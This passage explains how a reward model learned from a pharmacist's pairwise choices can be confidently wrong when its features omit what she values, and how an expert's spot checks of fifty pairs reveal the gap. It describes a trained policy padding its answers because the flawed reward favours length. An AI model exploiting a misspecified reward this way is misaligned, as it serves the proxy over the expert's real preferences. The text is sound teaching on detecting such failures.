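All these confidence bounds assume that the features include what the expert values. If they don't, more data narrows the bounds around the wrong answer. In the earlier example of a missing warning feature, the learned weight on length was +1.06, although the pharmacist dislikes length and her true weight is −0.5. With 1,000 such comparisons, the 95% range for that weight would run from 0.92 to 1.21, so even a pessimistic policy would pad its answers.

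The builder can make such errors less likely by giving the model more features, such as a frozen embedding alongside the hand-made ones. This widens the bounds, because the model must estimate more weights from the same comparisons, but a wide bound that contains the true reward is more useful than a narrow one that doesn't. If the model predicts held-out choices better with the added features, the original features had left something out.

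An expert has to keep checking what the policy writes, because new features can't fix an omission that nobody has noticed. Suppose the reward model predicts that the trained policy's answers will beat the approved reference answers 80% of the time. The pharmacist compares fifty pairs and prefers the new answer in 27 of them, or 54%. If the prediction were right, the standard error of her rate would be less than six percentage points, so the 26-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The builder should then stop training and ask her why she rejected the new answers. She may name the missing feature. The builder can also add her fifty choices to the data for the next fit, so that the data covers the kinds of answer the policy has started to write.
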